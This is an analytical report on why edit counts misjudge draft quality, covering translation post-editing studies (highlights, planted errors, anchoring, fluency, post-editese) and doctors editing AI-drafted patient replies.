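The Italian editors changed 5% of the text, measured in characters, without highlights and 12–16% with them. The Dutch editors changed less with highlights (9–11%) than without them (14%). The drafts in the two languages had similar numbers of errors, but anyone judging them by the edits would have ranked the Dutch drafts much worse than the Italian ones without highlights and slightly better with them.

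### Real errors or suggestion?

An editor may change a highlighted word because it is wrong or because the highlight makes it look wrong. To separate the two, the researchers checked whether editors who saw no highlights also tended to change the words that would have been highlighted. If they did, the highlights were probably finding real problems, but if only editors who saw the highlights changed those words, the highlights were probably prompting the edits.

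The table compares the two groups. The figures for unhighlighted text follow from the published ratios.

| Language and type of highlight | Highlighted text changed by editors who saw the highlights | Highlighted text changed by editors who didn't | Other text changed by editors who saw the highlights | Other text changed by editors who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
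| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

All the highlights marked real problems to some extent. Italian editors who saw no highlights were six times as likely to change text that a human highlight would have covered as text elsewhere (18% against 3%). Randomly placed highlights did little better than chance.

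The Italian editors who saw the highlights changed the marked text about twice as much as those who didn't, and the increase was even larger in the unmarked text. The highlights may have suggested edits to the marked text, but they can't have directly prompted edits elsewhere. Perhaps they made the editors suspicious of the whole draft, or perhaps the three Italian editors without highlights preferred to change little. The Dutch editors changed the marked text about as often whether or not they saw the highlights, but those who saw them changed less of the unmarked text, perhaps because they assumed it had already been checked.

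Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors could explain the contrast between the languages, but a single editor may be a simpler explanation for the Dutch result. Based on the published breakdown by speed, the three Dutch editors without highlights changed roughly 5%, 14% and 25% of the text. Without the heaviest editor, their average falls to about 9%, and the difference from the highlighted conditions disappears. The Italian increase is more robust, because even the heaviest of the three editors without highlights changed only about 10%, less than the average in any highlighted condition. In a related paper on error detectors, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) warn of "the brittleness of single-annotator evaluation practices". Using three editors per condition reduces this problem, but one editor can still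 change the result.

### More edits, same errors

The number of errors left after editing doesn't rise or fall with the amount of editing. Annotators marked errors in the raw drafts and every edited version of a sample of 148 segments.

| Condition | Italian text changed | Italian errors left (major) | Dutch text changed | Dutch errors left (major) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | – | 150 (55) | – | 134 (39) |
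| No highlights | 5% | 98 (19) | 14% | 101 (24) |
| Human highlights | 12% | 44 (6) | 10% | 120 (32) |
| Uncertainty highlights | 13% | 119 (42) | 11% | 84 (18) |
| Detector highlights | 16% | 99 (28) | 9% | 134 (30) |

Italian editors with detector highlights changed three times as much text as those without highlights, but left nearly the same number of errors. In Dutch, the versions edited with detector highlights had as many errors as the raw draft, though fewer major ones. Human highlights gave the best result in Italian and the second worst in Dutch. These figures show that two groups can leave similar numbers of errors after very different amounts of editing, but with three editors per condition, they can't establish which highlights work best.

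Editing speed didn't improve consistently either. Sarti and colleagues also had everyone edit a few more documents without highlights, to compare each person's speed with and without them. Two-thirds of the editors who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts, by up to a factor of two, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers suggest that a highlighted medical term may prompt an editor to check a reference, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. They also report that highlights sped up the Italian editors, but most of the coefficients in their model of editing time indicate longer times.

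Individual habits mattered more than the type of highlight. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the editor and the segment, but only 41% without them.

### Translators and authors

The editor's profession can also change the count. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, the four translators and linguists who edited the French abstracts had an average HTER of 8.0, more than ten points below the average for the 16 language-technology experts.

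The two groups edited different numbers of texts, but both corrected the same drafts of 24 abstracts. Annotators classified what each group did with those drafts.

| | Translators | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors repaired | 194 | 255 |
| Draft errors repaired badly | 33 | 30 |
| Draft errors left untouched | 131 | 68 |
| Harmless changes to correct text | 49 | 99 |
| New errors introduced | 26 | 33 |
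| **Errors in the final versions** | **190** | **131** |

The translators left 37% of the draft's known errors untouched (their missed error rate), compared with 19% for the experts. The experts' final versions also scored higher for quality, at 87 out of 100 compared with 78 for the translators' versions. The raw drafts scored 62.

The experts made 115 more changes than the translators. Successful corrections accounted for about half of the difference, and harmless rewording for most of the rest. The paper offers two explanations for the translators' low HTER. They may have followed the usual advice to change only what is necessary, or they may have lacked the knowledge to spot some errors. The table supports both explanations, since the translators made half as many unnecessary edits as the experts and missed nearly twice as many errors.

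We can't attribute all of this to profession, because the researchers encouraged the experts to edit their own papers. An author knows which French term colleagues use and what an ambiguous English phrase was meant to say. Authors may also care more about the wording of their own abstract, which could explain some of the unnecessary edits. There were also only four translators, so one careless text can affect the results. All the critical errors left after editing were in a single text by one of them.

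The difference was reversed in a study of legal translation. In *Effort in Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Sayar Öztürk and Kumcu (2025) had 21 people correct three legal documents translated from English into Turkish. Experienced translators put in more technical effort than inexperienced translators and legal experts combined. So no standard adjustment would convert a translator's edit count into an expert's.

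An edit count depends on the draft, the editor, the interface and, as the comparison of post-editors and reviewers showed, the instructions. If a company's HTER falls from 18 to 8, its drafts may have improved, or it may have switched from subject experts to translators and now be publishing more errors. To compare two engines, the company would need to have the same people edit both sets of drafts, using the same interface and instructions.

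### Planting errors

Even then, a low count could mean that the draft was good or that the editors missed its errors. A planted-error test can help tell these apart. Researchers put known errors into a draft, let people edit it as usual, and check how many of them remain.

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in each language before generating the detector and uncertainty highlights. In one medical abstract, they removed the negation from "no significant differences were found". In another, they replaced an enzyme's name with that of a different kind of enzyme. Six people, three per language, edited the passage containing each error in each condition. The table shows the percentage who corrected the error.

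| Planted error | No highlights | Human | Uncertainty | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 100 | 100 | 83 | 50 |
| Title translated literally | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Verb with opposite meaning | 67 | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Wrong term | 67 | 50 | 83 | 83 |
| Negation removed | 50 | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| Wrong name | 50 | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Name translated literally | 50 | 50 | 83 | 67 |
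| Numbers swapped | 17 | 50 | 33 | 67 |
| Wrong acronym | 17 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| Three wrong acronyms in another document (average) | 0 | 50 | 44 | 28 |
| **All 13 errors** | **44** | **63** | **60** | **60** |

Professionals without highlights missed more than half of these errors. With highlights, the share corrected rose by 16–20 percentage points, which the paper writes as 16–20%.

Much of that gain comes from the three acronyms in a single document, which nobody corrected without highlights. For the other ten errors, the rate was 57% without highlights and 65–70% with them. One of the three acronyms had no human or detector highlight in either language, yet some editors in those conditions corrected it. Other highlights may have made these editors more alert, or the editors may have been more careful to begin with.

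Marking an error also didn't guarantee that anyone would fix it. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, while the detector missed more than a third. Editors still corrected 60% of the errors in both conditions. All six people who edited the missing negation with uncertainty highlights saw a mark on it, but only two put the negation back.

*Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a stronger design, found a larger effect. Eight professional Dutch translators each edited eight short texts, two in each of four conditions, so a careful editor contributed equally to every condition. The texts contained 16 planted errors.

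| Condition | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.5% |
| Highlights from an error detector | 90.6% |
| Highlights from a model's proposed corrections | 90.6% |
| The same highlights, with the corrections shown | 84.4% |

With highlights alone, editors missed about 9% of planted errors, down from 37.5%. Keystrokes, editing time and the rated quality of the final texts did not change significantly, so measuring only effort would not have revealed the drop in missed errors.

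The result is a best case, because the error detector found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and van Tellingen and colleagues highlighted the other five by hand. A tool that marks two-thirds of serious errors would probably help less, and it might draw attention away from the ones it misses.

The editors in both experiments mostly didn't notice the benefit. In *QE4PE*, most said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One complained that they were "more of an eye distraction". In the follow-up, five of the eight translators thought the highlights made no difference to the errors they spotted. The translators liked the suggested corrections better, and six thought these made them faster, though the logs showed no overall gain. Suggestions also complicate the effort measures. An editor can accept one with a single click, which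 may change several words without any typing, so edit distance and keystrokes no longer measure the same work.

### From planted errors to real ones

A planted-error test measures the editing rather than the draft, but the result can help correct an edit count. If editors catch real and planted errors at the same rate, then:

*Estimated errors in the draft = real errors noticed ÷ share of planted errors noticed*

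In the opening example, Draft B had ten errors and its hurried corrector noticed four. Suppose the same person also notices four of ten planted errors, a detection rate of 0.4. Dividing the four real errors noticed by 0.4 gives the true total of ten, which the edit count alone did not show.

The estimate is rough because there are so few planted errors. Noticing four out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the draft could have between 5 and 33 errors. Researchers would need many more planted errors, or results pooled from many texts, to compare drafts this way.

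The planted errors also have to be about as hard to notice as the real ones. In *QE4PE*, the share corrected without highlights ranged from none to all, depending on the error. Planting only obvious mistakes would make the editing look thorough even if editors missed real errors in fluent text, which the next section covers. The test also can't count unnecessary edits, so someone has to judge each change, as the annotators of the French abstracts did.

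The same method could test people who review an agent's code. Someone could plant a bug in a pull request and see whether the reviewer finds it. The bug would have to pass the project's automated tests, because otherwise the tests could reveal it before the reviewer reads the code.

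## Errors left in place: fluent drafts, anchoring and unnecessary edits

Planted errors can show how many errors editors miss, but not why they miss them. Picinini and Ueffing's *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* describes a translator who corrected Portuguese machine translations of eBay product descriptions. The draft translated "parent and child" as the Portuguese for "father and son", and the translator left it unchanged, for which there are several possible reasons.

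| Cause | How "father and son" could get through | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The translator reads the English, but the draft's wording makes "father and son" seem close enough | Translating the phrase before seeing the draft |
| Not reading the source | The Portuguese makes sense on its own, so the translator never looks at the English | Making editors read the source |
| Trust in the machine | The translator assumes the system gets simple words right and checks only the hard ones | Telling editors how often the system is wrong |
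| Lack of time or skill | The translator is rushing, or doesn't know the right phrase | More time, or a more expert editor |

In every case the record is the same, an error that nobody touched, so an edit count can't tell the causes apart.

### What anchoring means

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

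Any influence the wheel had was a mistake, because it carried no information about the United Nations. An editor has good reason to stay close to a draft, which usually does carry information. Anchoring is a problem in post-editing only when an editor accepts an error they would have recognised when working from the source alone.

Anchoring is hard to observe without a comparison group. Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, examined 94 student translations into Polish of an awkward English sentence from a tourist website, which told visitors that "one can determine the ruins" of a church. About 70% of the students kept the idea that a visitor perceives the ruins, and about 70% kept the English sentence order. Litwin treats both as anchoring. But translators often keep the structure of a source when they can, and no group translated a better-worded version, so the students may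 have just been faithful to the text. They also had no machine draft, so the study doesn't test anchoring to one.

The priming test by Green and colleagues did have a comparison group. It gave good evidence that a draft affects wording, but it didn't show that the draft made anyone accept an error.

### A more natural draft

*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) compared how students corrected two French translations of the same 594-word newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union. GPT-5 produced both drafts. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and for natural French instead of phrasing copied from English. The plain draft translates "a paradigm shift is needed" almost word for word as "un changement de paradigme est nécessaire". The idiomatic draft has "un véritable changement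 de cap s'impose", roughly "a real change of course is essential".

Twelve master's students, all native French speakers with little training in post-editing, had 110 minutes to bring a draft up to the full standard. The researchers randomly assigned six students to each draft. Two experienced translators had already agreed on a list of errors in both drafts, and each then classified what every student did.

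The published edit totals include "missing edits", which are errors that a student did not correct. Since these aren't changes, the table lists them separately. The figures are averages of the two annotators' counts per student.

| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Missed error rate | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors repaired | 9.5 | 3.8 |
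| Errors repaired badly or only partly | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvements to text with no marked error | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Unnecessary but harmless changes | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| New errors introduced | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| **Changes made** | **35.8** | **21.4** |
| **Errors in the final version** | **27.3** | **22.3** |

The students made 40% fewer changes to the idiomatic draft, although it had only 23% fewer errors. Anyone judging the drafts by the number of changes would overrate the idiomatic one. If the students had missed the same share of errors in both drafts, they would have missed about 12 in the idiomatic draft instead of 17, and made about five more changes. These extra missed errors account for roughly a third of the difference in changes. The idiomatic draft also had fewer errors to fix, and the students reworded less of its correct text.

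One missed error was in a passage about a war that had horrified "European populations". The idiomatic draft has "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), which leaves out "European", and three of the six students didn't put it back. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the draft because it read well, or that its sentences were harder to compare with the English because their structure was different. They also wonder whether the students got bored because there was so little to fix. The experiment can't separate these explanations from one another or from anchoring.

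With six students per draft, one careless student can shift the result. Individual students missed 29% to 77% of the errors in the plain draft and 58% to 85% in the idiomatic one. A rank test on the 12 students' rates gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the gap is probably not just due to which students got which draft. But everyone worked on the same editorial, and another text might give a different result. The annotators also considered some of the idiomatic draft's errors more serious, but every error counts equally in these rates.

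### Fewer errors, but harder ones

The missed error rate can rise even if editors are just as careful as before. Suppose a draft has 20 obvious errors, of which an editor misses a quarter, and 10 subtle ones, of which the editor misses three-quarters. On average, the editor misses 12.5 of the 30 errors, or 42%. If a better system avoids 10 of the obvious errors, the same editor misses 10 of the remaining 20, or 50%, even though the final version has fewer errors.

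This could explain Yamada's results in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*. In an earlier experiment, 43 Japanese students had corrected Google's statistical translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada repeated it with 28 similar students and Google's newer neural translation of the same passage. The table compares the two pairs of drafts, counting only major errors in Yamada's pair. Yamada counts an error as missed even if the student tried to fix it and failed.

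| Draft | Errors in the draft | Missed error rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, statistical | 31 | 22% | 6.9 |
| Yamada, neural | 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, plain | 31 | 49% | 15.3 |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, idiomatic | 24 | 71% | 17.0 |

*Errors missed = errors in the draft × missed error rate*

The neural draft had two-thirds fewer errors, so it ended up with fewer missed errors despite the higher missed error rate. Yamada concludes that the difference between the two rates isn't significant. In the French experiment, the number of errors fell by less than a quarter while the missed error rate rose by almost half, so the students missed slightly more errors in total. At a missed error rate of 71%, they would have missed fewer errors in the idiomatic draft than in the plain one only if the idiomatic draft had contained 21 errors or fewer.

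Removing obvious errors can't explain that increase on its own, because it should never raise the number of missed errors. Either the idiomatic draft had new errors that were hard to notice, such as the missing "European", or its fluency made the students less careful, or both.

A single sentence contained 38% of the errors that Yamada's students left in the neural draft. In the English, Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to NeXT Computer", but in the Japanese draft he moved to NeXT. The Japanese reads naturally, and the students edited this sentence less than average, so most of them apparently didn't notice the error. In another sentence, Jobs "was credited" as a producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he became a member. The students edited this one more than average but often still got it wrong, for example by writing that Jobs had invested money. Yamada thinks that the students' weak English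 caused both errors and that neither is specific to post-editing. If so, anchoring isn't needed to explain them.

A good draft can also lead to a slightly worse final version. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, DeepL's French drafts of scientific abstracts scored highest before correction, but Systran's scored higher than DeepL's after correction (89.7 against 84.5 out of 100). About a tenth of Systran's errors changed the content, compared with about a quarter of DeepL's. Systran's more frequent errors included awkward style and the wrong register, which a reader can notice without the source. The comparison covers only 24 annotated drafts across three systems, so the difference could also come from the particular texts or editors.

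### Reading the source first

If editors miss errors because they neglect the source, showing it to them first might help. Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested this in *Source or Target First?* with 20 master's students in Geneva, who corrected a French or Italian machine translation of a 540-word English news article. For half of the article, the software showed each source segment first, and the students had to click to see the draft. For the other half, it showed the draft first.

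When the draft came first, the students spent an average of 58 seconds on it before opening the source. Many began editing or looking things up during that time, and some finished the segment before they checked the English source. When the source came first, they opened the draft after about four seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a segment once.

The students corrected 50% of the errors whether or not the source appeared first. The estimated benefit of showing it first was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 7.3. This rules out a large benefit from that change to the display. Neglect of the source could still be a cause of the missed errors, because students could read the English sentence once without checking every part of the draft against it.

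Some of the uncorrected half may not be clear errors. One professor per language marked the drafts, using the same system as for students' own translations. A stricter marker finds more errors, which makes editors appear to miss more.

### Do professionals miss fewer errors?

Volkart and colleagues studied students, as did Yamada, and these students had less practice than professionals at comparing two texts. However, the professionals' figures in this table all fall within the students' range.

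| Editors | Errors counted | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 students (Koponen and Salmi) | Word edits needed under the light standard | 8% |
| 28 students (Yamada, neural draft) | Major errors | 32% |
| 20 students (Volkart and colleagues) | All marked errors | 50% |
| 12 students (Scourneau and De Faria Pires) | All marked errors | 49–71% |
| 4 translators and linguists (*Machine Translation and Post-Editing*) | All marked errors | 37% |
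| 24 professionals (*QE4PE*, with or without highlights) | Planted serious errors | 37–56% |
| 8 professionals (*Smarter edits?*, no highlights) | Planted serious errors | 37.5% |

Some of these figures include bad repairs, while others count only errors that the editor left untouched. The five students with the lowest rate worked on poor drafts that needed about 89 word edits per text, and many of the errors in those drafts were probably obvious. The errors planted in the professionals' drafts included wrong acronyms in medical texts, which are much harder to spot. None of these studies gave the same draft to students and professionals, so the table can't show how much experience helps. Yamada also cites work by Comparin and Mendes in a business setting, where post-editors correctly fixed 85% of errors but left a relatively high number of errors of meaning.

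Picinini and Ueffing tried to find out why translators miss errors in ordinary commercial work. A second expert reviewed 14,986 words that the eBay translator had corrected and produced a perfect version. The first translator had accepted 270 of the machine's errors, about 18 per 1,000 words. In one of them, "bar", meaning the legal profession, was translated as a place that serves drinks. From their own experience, Picinini and Ueffing consider a translation good if it has no more than two errors of any kind per 1,000 words.

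They wanted to exclude errors that the translator had missed by skipping segments or rushing. To find these, they calculated the average amount of editing over the previous 30 segments and looked for stretches where it dropped. One drop, near segment 441, came from segments that the translator had not edited properly. Another turned out to be harmless, so a drop alone didn't prove that the translator had missed errors.

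They call the remaining accepted errors "bias" and describe them as conscious decisions to accept the machine's suggestion, but we can't tell from the texts whether they were conscious. Lack of knowledge is a reasonable explanation when a translator changes an error and still gets it wrong, but it can also lead a translator to leave an error alone. The method can identify some rushed work, but it can't separate anchoring from ignorance or misplaced trust.

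The eBay data do show how missed errors distort edit counts. The translator had changed fewer of the words in segments with accepted errors than in the others, about 21% compared with 26%. But the second expert then had to change 20% of the words in the segments with accepted errors and only 9% in the others.

### Who editors think wrote the draft

If trust causes editors to miss errors, changing what they believe about a draft should change how well they correct it. Daems and Macken tested this fairly directly by misleading professionals about who or what had produced a translation. The professionals improved machine translations most when they thought a person had written them. Li and Daems add that professionals also improved human translations more when they thought a machine had produced them. These results don't support a simple rule that people check machine output less carefully than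 human work, or the reverse.

In Li and Daems' own experiment, the 16 Chinese students who guessed the source before revising worked on two short English translations, one of a news text and one from a literary essay. For each text, the human and machine versions each had eight errors, with the same total severity. The researchers scored each revision by subtracting the severity of new errors from the severity of corrected ones.

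By this measure, the students removed 30% of the errors from the machine translation of the essay but 1% from the human translation. For the news text, the figures were 21% and 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Daems think the machine's errors were easier to notice because more of them changed the meaning. That seems to conflict with the finding that fluent drafts hide errors of meaning. One possible reason is that the students were editing in their second language, which would make clumsy English harder for them to notice.

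The effect of belief is much less certain. Of the eight students who revised the human news translation, four thought a person had written it and removed 20% of the errors, while the other four removed 4%. But the students formed these beliefs by reading the text, so the belief may not have caused the better editing. One student noticed the misspelling "calender" in the essay and took it as a sign of a human translator. Someone who reads closely can both guess the source correctly and find more errors. Only an experiment that assigns the belief, as Daems and Macken's did, can separate the effect of belief from that of close reading.

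### Changing what was already right

Unnecessary edits, by contrast, raise the edit count and make a draft look worse than it is. About 40% of the edits by Koponen and Salmi's students were unnecessary, a figure that includes edits that introduced an error.

Whether an edit was necessary depended heavily on its type. About 80% of word-order changes and 70% of deletions were unnecessary, while 84% of insertions were necessary. Finnish word order is fairly free, so most reordering was a matter of style. An evaluator could therefore discount word-order changes when judging an English–Finnish draft, but the figures would not apply to a language with stricter word order.

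Some of the unnecessary edits did improve the text. Finnish has separate singular and plural forms of "you", the draft used both, and some students made them consistent. Koponen and Salmi counted these edits as unnecessary because the task was light post-editing. In other cases, one choice led to several edits, because replacing a Finnish verb can mean changing the endings of the nouns that go with it, and they counted each changed word separately.

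Even experienced annotators disagree about which edits are unnecessary. In the French experiment, one annotator counted 37 unnecessary edits to the plain draft and 46 to the idiomatic one. The other counted 57 and 31, so they disagreed even about which draft had more.

Editing correct text can also introduce errors. Scourneau and De Faria Pires' annotators judged that when students changed text with no marked error, about 35% of the changes improved it, 40% made no difference and 25% introduced an error. These changes made up 55% of all the students' changes to the plain draft and 73% of those to the idiomatic one.

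An edit count can match the number of errors in a draft by accident. In Geneva, the French draft had 52 marked errors. At the average correction rate, a student would fix about 26 of them and make roughly 25 optional changes elsewhere. The total of about 51 is close to the error count only because the optional changes nearly offset the missed errors. A student who corrected every error and changed nothing else would make 52 changes.

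### Traces of the draft

A corrected text can contain no errors and still differ from what a translator would have written alone. Translations tend to differ from texts originally written in the same language in ways scholars call translationese, such as simpler vocabulary and sentence patterns carried over from the source. Post-editese refers to the features that distinguish corrected machine translations from translations written from scratch.

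Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared from-scratch translations, corrected machine translations and raw machine translations in three collections of texts covering five language directions. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In all six comparisons, from-scratch translations had the most varied vocabulary. Corrected translations were 1–5% less varied and raw machine translations 3–11% less. The order of nouns, verbs and other word types was also closer to the typical patterns of the source language in corrected translations than in from-scratch ones. Editors had apparently removed only some of the patterns introduced by machine translation.

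The comparison is uneven in two of the collections. In one, professionals corrected the drafts but volunteers translated from scratch. In the other, the from-scratch translators worked from a Czech original, while the machines translated German, English or Spanish versions of it. Only the Chinese–English news collection compares professionals working from texts originally written in the source language. The vocabulary in its corrected translations was 4.8% less varied, so the effect appears there too, but in only one language direction.

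Other researchers have had mixed results. Toral cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a computer program using 55 features could tell corrected news translations from those written from scratch. Castilho and colleagues examined two literary texts in Brazilian Portuguese and found post-editese in only one.

The French experiment suggests why the results might vary. The idiomatic draft's vocabulary was 5.6% more varied than the plain draft's, and after correction the difference was still 5.5%, so the students' final vocabulary depended on which draft they had started from. The difference in sentence structure shrank from 13% to 3% on the main measure and was no longer significant. If final vocabulary generally depends on the draft, post-editese should be strong when a system writes repetitively and weak when its vocabulary is as varied as a translator's.

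These traces are better evidence of a draft's influence than of poor quality. Toral points out that repeated vocabulary can be desirable in technical texts, where a reader needs each part to have the same name throughout. The post-editing guidelines also recommend keeping acceptable words from the draft.

### When a draft improves the final text

Several studies have found that corrected machine translations are as good as translations written from scratch, or better. Toral's review includes positive results from Guerberof in 2009 and from Plitt and Masselot in 2010, and Green and colleagues' raters also preferred corrected sentences. But the result can depend on the measure. In Fiederer and O'Brien's 2009 study of German translations of a software manual, raters scored the corrected machine translations higher for accuracy and the from-scratch translations higher for style, and chose a from-scratch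 translation as their favourite 63% of the time.

A draft can improve the final translation even when translators miss many of its errors, because they also make mistakes when they work alone. Suppose someone would make 20 errors translating a text from scratch. If they instead edit a draft with 24 errors, miss 12 and introduce three, the final version has 15. Scourneau and De Faria Pires had no from-scratch group, so their results can't show whether the students would have done better without GPT-5. The final versions based on the idiomatic draft had fewer errors overall than those based on the plain one, even though the students missed more errors in the idiomatic draft.

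A better test would have the same people translate some texts from scratch and correct plain and fluent drafts of others, rotating the texts so that each appears in every condition. Reviewers who didn't know how each translation was made would then count all the errors and weight them by severity. To test whether fluency makes errors harder to notice, the researchers could plant identical errors, such as the same wrong number, in the plain and fluent drafts. If editors missed more of them in the fluent drafts, differences between the errors couldn't explain it.

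## AI-drafted replies and learning from edits

Unlike a translator, a doctor correcting an AI-drafted reply to a patient has no source text that contains the right answer. The patient's message and medical record supply the facts, but the doctor has to decide what to advise and then notice where the draft departs from that advice. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, so several groups have studied how doctors edit these drafts.

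### Faulty drafts that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medication's name, which careful proofreading could catch. Another gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, which takes current knowledge to spot. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. A reader might miss these two errors without first working out the diagnosis from the patient's message.

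PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Seven to nine doctors (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. So for every faulty draft, at least four doctors either edited something else or tried to fix the error and failed. A hospital that logged edits might take those doctors' changes as evidence that someone had checked the reply.

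People therefore also under-correct when there is no source text. They missed a larger share of errors than the 37.5–56% missed by professional translators who looked for planted errors without highlights, but the two sets of errors differ too much to show that replies are harder to correct than translations.

After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. These views are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were correct. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability was part of the problem, because people become less vigilant when most drafts are fine.

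All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. It may also overstate how often doctors send drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

### Edited replies resemble the draft

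*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared edited drafts with doctors' unaided replies. Six radiation oncologists first each answered 26 invented messages from cancer patients as they would in their normal practice. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were acceptable to send.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Annotators sorted the content of every reply into ten categories. The edited drafts didn't differ significantly in content from the unedited ones, but they differed clearly from the doctors' own replies. The unedited drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and were less likely to include instructions to come in or a description of what the doctor would do next.

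Agreement between doctors on the content of a reply rose from 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suspect anchoring, with doctors adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. A more favourable explanation is that doctors may write tersely because typing takes time, and are happy to send a fuller answer when it is already written. But the doctors thought the drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and of death in one, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was.

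In these results, the same drafts look nearly finished when compared with their edited versions, as in HTER, but almost useless when compared with replies that doctors wrote independently, as in TER.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) made the independent comparison on a larger scale, without asking anyone to edit. Their program checks whether the content of each sentence in a clinician's own reply appears in the draft. It counts missing content as an addition the clinician would have to make, and draft content with no match in the reply as a deletion. They estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

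That percentage should be interpreted carefully. Suppose a clinician would write seven sentences and the draft has 15, three of which match the clinician's. The best commercial model's results are close to these proportions.

| Way of reaching the clinician's reply | Sentences deleted | Sentences written | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the draft | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Delete the whole draft, then write | 15 | 7 | 22 |
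| Start from a blank page | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Correcting the draft takes 27% fewer edits than deleting it and starting again, and the score measures this saving. Correcting the draft also takes more than twice as many edits as writing from scratch with no draft, though deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one.

A colleague's reply, used as a draft, scored only 24%, so much of the mismatch comes from clinicians answering the same message differently. Results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that real clinicians would delete far less than the program assumes.

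The comparison also shows omissions that an editor could easily overlook, because a draft that leaves out a question it should have asked can still read as a complete answer. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models with no special instructions or training.

### What happens to time in real clinics

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied 52 volunteer doctors at UC San Diego. It randomly assigned 25 to receive AI drafts immediately and 27 to receive them three weeks later, and also tracked 70 doctors who hadn't volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, having drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant, and replies became 17.9% longer.

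In one of their examples, a draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the greeting and a remark about the patient's knee, then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. Edits like this can take time because the doctor has to read and reject the draft's advice before writing something else.

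*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) measured both edits and time at a Dutch academic hospital. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They chose to start 58% of them from the AI draft and the rest from a blank page, but more than half of the replies that started from a draft ended up with less than a 10% word match to it. The times in the table are medians, so the reading and writing times don't add up exactly to the total.

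| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading (s) | Writing (s) | Total (s) | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| Draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft wrote faster, but the extra reading cancelled out nearly all of the gain. The four-second difference in total time was not significant. Clinicians chose when to use the draft, so the three groups of messages may have differed in difficulty.

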